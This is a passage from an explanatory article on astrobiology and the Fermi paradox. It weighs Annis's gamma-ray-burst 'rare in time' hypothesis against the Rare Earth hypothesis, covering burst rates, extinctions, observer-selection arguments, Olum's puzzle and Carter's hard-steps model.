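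These results assume that each catastrophe resets most planets, but the estimates above put Q far lower for real bursts. According to Piran and Jimenez, a quarter of the Galaxy's stars lie within 2 kiloparsecs of its centre. A burst at the centre with that reach, and with beams covering a fiftieth of the sky, would hit about half a per cent of planets, so Q would be about 0.005. The rate of catastrophes in the 2008 model also falls slowly, by a factor of seven in 10 Gyr, compared with a factor of 400 in 15 Gyr in Annis's model.

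Vukotić and Ćirković (2010), in *Cellular Automation of Galactic Habitable Zone*, added space to the model. They divided a ring-shaped zone into cells, each representing one planetary system in one of four states: no life, simple life, complex life or a technological civilization. The simulation covered 10 Gyr in steps of 5 Myr. The typical times for moving up a state were 3 Gyr, 600 Myr and 100 Myr, and civilizations could also settle neighbouring cells. They varied the rates of settlement and catastrophe and counted the civilizations at the end. The number changed smoothly for some settings and abruptly for others, which they took as a sign that certain combinations of rates might explain why we have detected no other civilizations. They warned against drawing conclusions from such preliminary work. The catastrophes listed for this model strike only civilizations, so it does not test whether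 catastrophes kept complex life from producing intelligence.

### Survivors and recovery

Annis assumed that every burst resets the evolution of intelligence. Sade and colleagues tested this assumption against Earth's history and found that life was much better sheltered from bursts than Annis assumed.

The direct flash lasts seconds or minutes, so it strikes only one hemisphere. Using maps of the continents over the last 540 Myr, Sade and colleagues calculated that a randomly placed burst never had more than a 5.8 per cent chance of facing at least 90 per cent of the land. Ćirković had answered the objection that a burst strikes only one hemisphere by pointing out that ozone loss and cosmic rays affect the whole planet and last much longer than the flash. Sade and colleagues agree about the ozone, but note that water and soil still block ultraviolet light. Human ancestors lived in water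 until 375 to 350 Myr ago, and later spent most of the age of the dinosaurs active at night or in burrows. That leaves only 100 to 200 Myr in which intense daytime ultraviolet light would have threatened them directly.

Sade and colleagues acknowledge that the collapse of food chains could still have killed sheltered animals, but they argue that other lineages would have taken over, and that even the loss of every exposed species would have set evolution back by about 100 Myr at most. On this estimate, bursts hold back intelligence only where they occur more often than once every 100 to 200 Myr. This threshold is close to Annis's, so the disagreement is mainly about how often lethal bursts occur. Sade and colleagues conclude that bursts do not contribute significantly to the Fermi paradox. Shorter recovery also weakens Annis's original model with fully synchronized bursts, because with T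 = 100 Myr, about nine sufficiently long quiet intervals began more than 2 Gyr ago.

Ćirković and Vukotić expected much longer delays. Following the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, they held that evolution depends heavily on accidents, so a biosphere diverted from the path to intelligence would probably not return to it soon. The fossil record shows that diversity recovers within tens of millions of years, but intelligence is known to have evolved only once, so nobody can say how long it would take to evolve again.

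### Metals and the burst rate

Long bursts, the most dangerous kind, occur mainly in small galaxies with few metals. *Protecting Life in the Milky Way* (2006) objected that the Milky Way should therefore have few of them, because it is rich in metals. Piran and Jimenez accepted the effect and cut their estimate of the burst rate by a factor of ten. This lowered their estimate of the chance of a lethal burst at Earth in the last 500 Myr from 90 per cent to the 50 per cent given above, which they still considered significant.

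The effect partly supports Annis's explanation, because the young Galaxy had fewer metals and its burst rate should have fallen more steeply than star formation did. Piran and Jimenez concluded that life like Earth's could not have existed anywhere more than about 5 Gyr ago. Gowanlock disagreed after simulating bursts with and without a dependence on metals. In the simulations, at least 65 per cent of stars escaped a lethal burst over the last 1 Gyr, and a large fraction of planets would have survived the more dangerous earlier period too. This is difficult to reconcile with Annis's explanation, which accounts for the silence only if almost no planet has had enough time.

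### Evidence from Earth and its surroundings

Linking a gamma-ray burst to a known mass extinction would at least show that such events matter. Adrian Melott and colleagues proposed that a burst caused the late Ordovician extinction, about 445 Myr ago. A supernova is another possible cause. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025) counts 24,706 hot stars near the Sun and derives a rate of 2.0 to 2.5 supernovae per Gyr within 20 parsecs (65 light years) of Earth, close enough to destroy the ozone layer. At that rate, about one would have occurred in the last 500 Myr. The paper therefore includes supernovae among the possible causes of the late Ordovician extinction, the late Devonian one 372 Myr ago, or both. Both extinctions coincided with intense glaciation, which ozone loss might have triggered.

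The match in rates is weak evidence, because about one nearby supernova would be expected in that time whether or not it caused either extinction. The match also depends on the assumed lethal distance. Prantzos used 8 parsecs, which would reduce the census's rate about sixteenfold. He added that even if lethal supernovae occurred every 250 Myr, life on land would probably have time to recover between them.

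Barnes and colleagues used a much stricter criterion, asking how often explosions or close encounters between stars kill everything on a planet, microbes included. In their simulations of galaxy formation, only about 0.1 per cent of stars in a galaxy like the Milky Way have ever experienced such an event, and gamma-ray bursts contribute little. This does not refute Annis, whose argument requires only that land animals die. But Barnes and colleagues also point out that biodiversity recovered about 10 Myr after the late Ordovician extinction, which had removed 85 per cent of marine species, and they consider that a minor delay.

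Better records of past explosions may become available. Ćirković and Vukotić predicted in 2008 that the Moon's surface would preserve traces of radiation that coincide with major extinctions on Earth. *Paleodetectors for neutrino signals from diverse Galactic stellar collapses* (2026) discusses searching ancient minerals for traces left by neutrinos from supernovae. These traces could reveal the average supernova rate over the minerals' lifetime and perhaps periods when nearby supernovae were unusually frequent.

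## Whether our own existence favours either hypothesis

Under the Rare Earth hypothesis, we live on one of the few planets suited to complex life, whereas under Annis's hypothesis we live near the end of a delay that affected planets throughout the Galaxy. Whether our existence favours either hypothesis depends on how we count observers.

### Selection in both hypotheses

The Universe has so many galaxies that at least one civilization almost certainly exists somewhere under either hypothesis. If that existence is our only evidence, it does not change the hypotheses' relative probabilities. Ćirković noted this similarity in observer selection in the 2004 abstract.

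Some philosophers prefer a stronger rule, the self-indication assumption, which favours a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies. In the earlier example, the Galaxy has six complex biospheres today if complex life is rare in space and a million if it is rare in time. If the same share of them produce observers, the rule favours rarity in time by about 170,000 to one. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) caution in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* that the rule also favours any bizarre theory that posits enough observers. Nick Bostrom and Ćirković had already pointed out that it would make an enormous or infinite universe almost certain without any astronomical evidence.

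Annis's hypothesis also has to explain why we exist during the transition, which takes up only about one per cent of the Galaxy's history. In *Cosmic Irony*, Ćirković argued that this is a selection effect. Humans could not have appeared before the transition, because catastrophes would have interrupted their evolution. They could not have appeared long after it either, because others would already have occupied the available niches, which is also why nobody expects to find an unknown Stone Age tribe in present-day Europe.

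The second half of this argument assumes that settlers leave no young biospheres to develop undisturbed. Even if that is true, the argument explains only when new civilizations arise, not why we belong to one instead of being among the far more numerous descendants of an old one.

### Olum's puzzle

The physicist Ken Olum turned this point into a puzzle in 2004. In an infinite universe, some civilizations should have spread through their galaxies. Olum supposed that a large civilization has 10¹⁹ members and a small one, like ours, 10¹⁰. Even if 90 per cent of civilizations are small, the share of observers who live in them is

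(0.9 × 10¹⁰) / (0.9 × 10¹⁰ + 0.1 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 10⁻⁸.

If we reason as though we were randomly chosen observers, we should be almost certain to belong to a large civilization, but we don't. Olum considered several explanations, including that anthropic reasoning fails, that we should count civilizations instead of individuals, and that we are a lost colony, but he found none of them likely.

Ćirković, in *Too Early?*, replied that Olum had ignored time. Few civilizations need to have become large *so far*, even if many eventually will. In his illustrative model, the share of civilizations that are large at time t is

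p(t) = p₀ [1 − exp(−t/τ)],

where p₀ is the eventual share and τ is the timescale on which the Universe becomes less hostile. At least one of three things must then be true: nearly all observers already live in large civilizations, almost no civilization ever becomes large, or t is much smaller than τ. Ćirković chose the last, because it conflicts with no observation and requires no assumptions about alien societies.

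The model does not work with the gamma-ray burst timescale he suggested for τ. For even half of all observers to live in small civilizations, p(t) must be about 10⁻⁹. With Olum's p₀ of 0.1 and t = 10 Gyr, that requires a τ of about a billion Gyr. Annis's value of 2.5 Gyr makes p(t) about 0.098, so nearly all observers would already live in large civilizations.

Ćirković acknowledged that the model was unrealistic and proposed multiplying several such factors, one for each stage of evolution. Four equal factors would still need timescales of about 1,000 Gyr each. The factor 1 − exp(−t/τ) is also the probability that a random event with an average waiting time of τ has happened by time t, so a stage with τ much longer than t has the same effect as an evolutionary step so improbable that few planets complete it. This is closer to the pessimistic view of intelligence than to Annis's.

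A sharp threshold would work better than this gradual rise, because if no civilization could spread before a certain date, the Galaxy might contain no large civilizations yet. But Olum's argument concerns all galaxies, and some presumably became safe long before ours. The threshold would answer his argument only if fewer than about one civilization in a billion, across all galaxies, had become large.

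The reply also counts only observers alive now. Ćirković defended this by arguing that we should use what we know about roughly which epoch we live in. If we also count future observers, our position becomes very unusual again in a Galaxy about to fill with life. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott concluded in 1993 that practically no ordinary civilizations grow without limit.

This objection also applies to the Rare Earth hypothesis if humans go on to settle the Galaxy. But that hypothesis doesn't require them to, whereas Annis expected the Galaxy to fill. Olum's puzzle therefore counts more heavily against Annis, at least for those who accept reasoning as if we were randomly chosen observers.

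### A special time and a special place

Ćirković objected to the Rare Earth hypothesis because it makes our location special, but Annis's hypothesis makes our epoch special. Whether this violates the Copernican principle less depends on what it means to be typical in time.

Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, argued that this has no clear meaning. On large scales the Universe looks much the same everywhere, so one can average a quantity over a sufficiently large volume and compare the local value with the result. No similar principle holds for time, because the Universe evolves. The analogous average of a quantity A is

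⟨A⟩ = lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ A(t) dt, as T goes to infinity.

This average is zero for star formation, since galaxies will eventually run out of gas and the future after that is endless. By this standard, any epoch in which stars form is atypical. Restricting the average to epochs with observers does not solve the problem, because the smallest stars last up to 10¹³ years and may have inhabited planets long after star formation ends. Ćirković and Balbi concluded that we cannot say whether our epoch is typical and should not base arguments on the assumption that it is.

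If they are right, the special epoch is no longer a clear objection to Annis. But they allow that the question can make sense within a limited period whose conditions are well enough understood. In Annis's model, the history of the Galaxy so far is such a period, and a transition that occupies one per cent of it is unusual.

The Copernican objection to the Rare Earth hypothesis has a similar weakness. In the 2009 review, Ćirković noted that a random location would almost certainly be in intergalactic space, so the Copernican principle is useful only when combined with observer selection. Earth could be typical of planets with complex life even if such planets are extremely rare. The principle therefore gives little reason to think that our time is special rather than our place.

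### Carter's argument

A different argument from our existence supports rarity in space. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter compared how long intelligence took to appear on Earth, about 5 Gyr, with the Sun's lifetime of about 10 Gyr. Biological evolution and the burning of a star are different processes, so he saw no reason for their timescales to be similar. There are three possibilities for the average time that intelligence needs:

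- If it is much shorter than the star's lifetime, we should have appeared much earlier.
- If it is about the same, that is an unexplained coincidence.
- If it is much longer, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do must produce it before their star fails, often late in its life.

Carter chose the third, which explains the observed coincidence by selection and implies that intelligence is very rare.

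He attributed the long average time to a few "hard steps", each of which typically takes longer than a planet remains habitable. The probability of completing n such steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. On the rare planets where all n steps occur, they divide the habitable period L into roughly equal parts, leaving on average L/(n + 1) after the last one. If L is the Sun's entire lifetime, about half remains, which suggests one hard step.

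Later climate models reduced the estimated time remaining for complex life on Earth to about 1 Gyr. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) used a habitable period of 5.4 Gyr with 1.1 Gyr left, which gives n = 5.4/1.1 − 1, or about 3.9 steps. In 2008, Andrew Watson had found that four steps fit best, while Carter's revised estimate was five or six.

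Hard steps would supply something that the Rare Earth hypothesis lacks: a reason why planets with animals hardly ever produce a civilization that spreads.

Ćirković and colleagues rejected Carter's starting point, that evolution and stars each have a single well-defined timescale. A planet may stay continuously habitable for much less time than its star shines, since global glaciations, impacts or gamma-ray bursts can interrupt evolution. They also followed Mario Livio in arguing that the timescales may be linked, because a star's ultraviolet light affects how quickly oxygen and ozone accumulate, and land animals need both. They cited P. A. Wilson's objection that we can infer little about an average from a single case that was selected because it produced us.

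These objections weaken Carter's conclusion, but they do not show that catastrophes caused the delay. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accepted that changing rates of gamma-ray bursts make a constant-rate model too simple, but replied that an alternative must also explain why earlier steps took so long. On Earth, eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells, including all animals and plants) appeared about 2 Gyr after life began. Annis's mechanism does not explain why they took that long, because the bursts kill land animals and microbes in the sea would have been comparatively safe.

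In their 2009 reply, Ćirković and colleagues denied that evolution tends towards intelligence, which they compared to a spiral shell with one particular pitch angle. This is also in tension with the rest of the reply, because if intelligence is that accidental, long quiet intervals need not produce it on many planets, and the Galaxy may stay empty even after the catastrophes become rare.

### The case for unlikely steps

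Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested Carter's reasoning against the dates of four transitions: the origins of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They treated each as a random event with an unknown average waiting time. For any set of average waiting times, they calculated the probability of the observed dates and divided it by the probability that all four transitions would occur while Earth was habitable. This corrects for selection, since observers exist only where all four occurred.

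When every β is very large, the probability of the observed dates falls as 1/βⁿ, but so does the probability of finishing in time. The correction divides the first by the second, and the ratio approaches a constant, n!/Lⁿ. Earth's history therefore cannot distinguish a step that takes a thousand Gyr on average from one that takes a billion Gyr. It is evidence against very fast steps, which would have happened sooner.

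The result then depends heavily on the initial assumptions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave equal probability to each order of magnitude of β between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10¹⁰ Gyr. Before considering the dates, this gave an 18 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has more than a one per cent chance of producing intelligence. The dates reduced this probability to 0.03 per cent. After including them, the probability that the chance is above one in 10¹² was only 1.4 per cent. If the chance is below one in 10¹², even a billion Earth-like planets would probably not produce a second civilization.

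Lowering the upper limit on β makes the result less pessimistic. With three transitions, the limit would have to be as low as about 40 Gyr to give even a 10 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has more than a one in ten chance of success. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered a limit that low unreasonable. But their choice of limit reflects ignorance about biology, so the calculation shows mainly that our existence cannot rule out extremely improbable steps. The self-indication assumption reverses the conclusion.

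### Late windows instead of hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, offered another explanation for the long delays. Each step may have been probable once Earth's environment allowed it, but the environment changed slowly. Carter had found it hard to think of a reason for a long delay, and they replied that it is easy for geologists.

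The main example is oxygen. The highest permanent human settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. Earth's atmosphere reached such levels reliably only 420 to 400 Myr ago, after about 91 per cent of the planet's history. Open fires need about 88 per cent of today's level, so an industrial civilization could not have developed much earlier either. Animals and other eukaryotes need far less oxygen, but the atmosphere had almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 Gyr ago.

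Proponents of hard steps point out that some transitions happened only once. Mills and colleagues answered that other instances may have died out without leaving traces, or that the first success may have prevented later ones by occupying the available niches. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the ancestors of chloroplasts only once, until they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had done something similar 90 to 140 Myr ago. Only three photosynthetic species of its group are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognized them as a second origin.

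Mills and colleagues did not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. If they are right, the case for rare intelligence weakens, but Annis's hypothesis gains little support. In their account, the delay comes from each planet's own history, so older planets would still have a head start, other things being equal.

Their model is also compatible with the Rare Earth hypothesis. A planet's mass, composition or distance from its star may determine whether oxygen ever builds up, and nobody knows how typical Earth is in this respect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a related idea by assuming that two late transitions could occur only after oxygen had risen. Faster transitions became more plausible, but over 60 per cent of the probability remained on rates that give intelligence less than a one in 10¹² chance of arising.

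### An early date without catastrophes

Hanson and colleagues accepted that advanced life requires hard steps and asked why humans are so early. If life can also develop around small, long-lived stars, planets have far more time ahead of them than they have had so far. Since the chance of completing n hard steps by time t rises as tⁿ, more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless n is less than three and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 Gyr.

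Their explanation is that some civilizations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and prevent others from arising in the regions they control. New civilizations can appear only before the expansion reaches their region, so they must appear early. This is close to Ćirković's comparison with a Stone Age tribe, but it doesn't need gamma-ray bursts, because the difficulty of the steps prevents civilizations from appearing sooner.

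The two explanations imply very different numbers of civilizations. Hanson and colleagues estimated that expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the Universe, that each will eventually control between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 Myr to 2 Gyr. Such civilizations would therefore be extremely rare in space as well as late, whereas Annis expected many civilizations within our own Galaxy.

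The deadline does not solve Olum's puzzle, since most observers would still belong to expanding civilizations. Hanson and colleagues avoid the puzzle by treating humanity's date as typical of the dates when civilizations begin, which in effect counts civilizations instead of individuals. Olum had considered this solution, among others, unlikely.

### Evidence about planets

Reasoning about observers gives no agreed answer, so evidence about the individual Rare Earth conditions matters more, and some of it has gone against Ward and Brownlee. Besides the simulations that cast doubt on Jupiter's role as a shield, Ćirković and Balbi listed two failed predictions: that giant planets very close to their stars would be common in the Milky Way, and that elliptical galaxies would be uninhabitable. Such giants may destroy smaller planets as they move inward, so finding fewer of them than predicted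 makes Earths look more common.

Plate tectonics may work against complex life in one respect. Ćirković and colleagues cited a proposal by the planetary scientist Christopher McKay that it delayed the appearance of animals on Earth by keeping oxygen low. On a planet without plate tectonics, the period when microbes are the only life might last only about 100 Myr. The proposal does not show that the planet's climate would then stay stable for long enough, and climate stability was Ward and Brownlee's main reason for requiring plate tectonics.

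Ćirković also objected on philosophical grounds that if a natural explanation of life requires an accident with odds of, say, one in 10¹⁰⁰, a creationist could argue that a supernatural origin is more plausible. He acknowledged that this doesn't apply to microbes, which are common under the Rare Earth hypothesis, but thought it could apply to animals and intelligence. The objection has little force against the hypothesis, because a chance of one in 10⁹ per Earth-like planet would be low enough to make us alone in the Galaxy.

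### What searches could find

Both hypotheses allow microbes to be common, so finding them elsewhere would not decide between the two. Finding complex life would be more informative, because many Earth-like planets should have it by now if Annis is right, whereas Ward and Brownlee would expect very few.

Future telescopes may provide indirect evidence from atmospheres. If there are no hard steps, Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on older Earth-like planets, and signs of technology to be common on those that are old enough. Under Annis's hypothesis, a planet's age should matter less than the time since the last catastrophe. A survey that found complex life on many planets but civilizations on none would not fit the simple form of either view.

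The Rare Earth hypothesis gives little reason to expect searches for civilizations to succeed. Annis's hypothesis gives more, and Ćirković drew two predictions from it. Civilizations should have similar ages, since the same catastrophes delayed them all, so we need not expect to talk to beings a billion years ahead of us. They should also be more common in the outer parts of the galactic habitable zone, where fewer stars explode.

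However, "similar" is relative. If a thousand civilizations arise over 1 Gyr, as in the earlier example, one appears every million years on average. That is thousands of times as long as humans have had radio, so even close contemporaries would probably be far ahead of us or not yet technological.

The failure to detect signals is so far weak evidence for either hypothesis. Mills and colleagues point out that most researchers in the field do not find it puzzling, because they have searched only a small part of the possibilities. The limited search does not explain why nobody has settled the Solar System, which is the harder part of the Fermi paradox.

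### Reception

Ćirković and his collaborators did much of the later work to develop the 2004 paper's argument. In their reply to Carter, he and colleagues concluded, almost repeating the paper's title, that Earth "may be rare in time, not in space".

Ćirković wrote in 2009 that the Rare Earth hypothesis had become something of a default position in many astrobiological circles. Neither Ward nor Brownlee appears to have published a reply to his paper.
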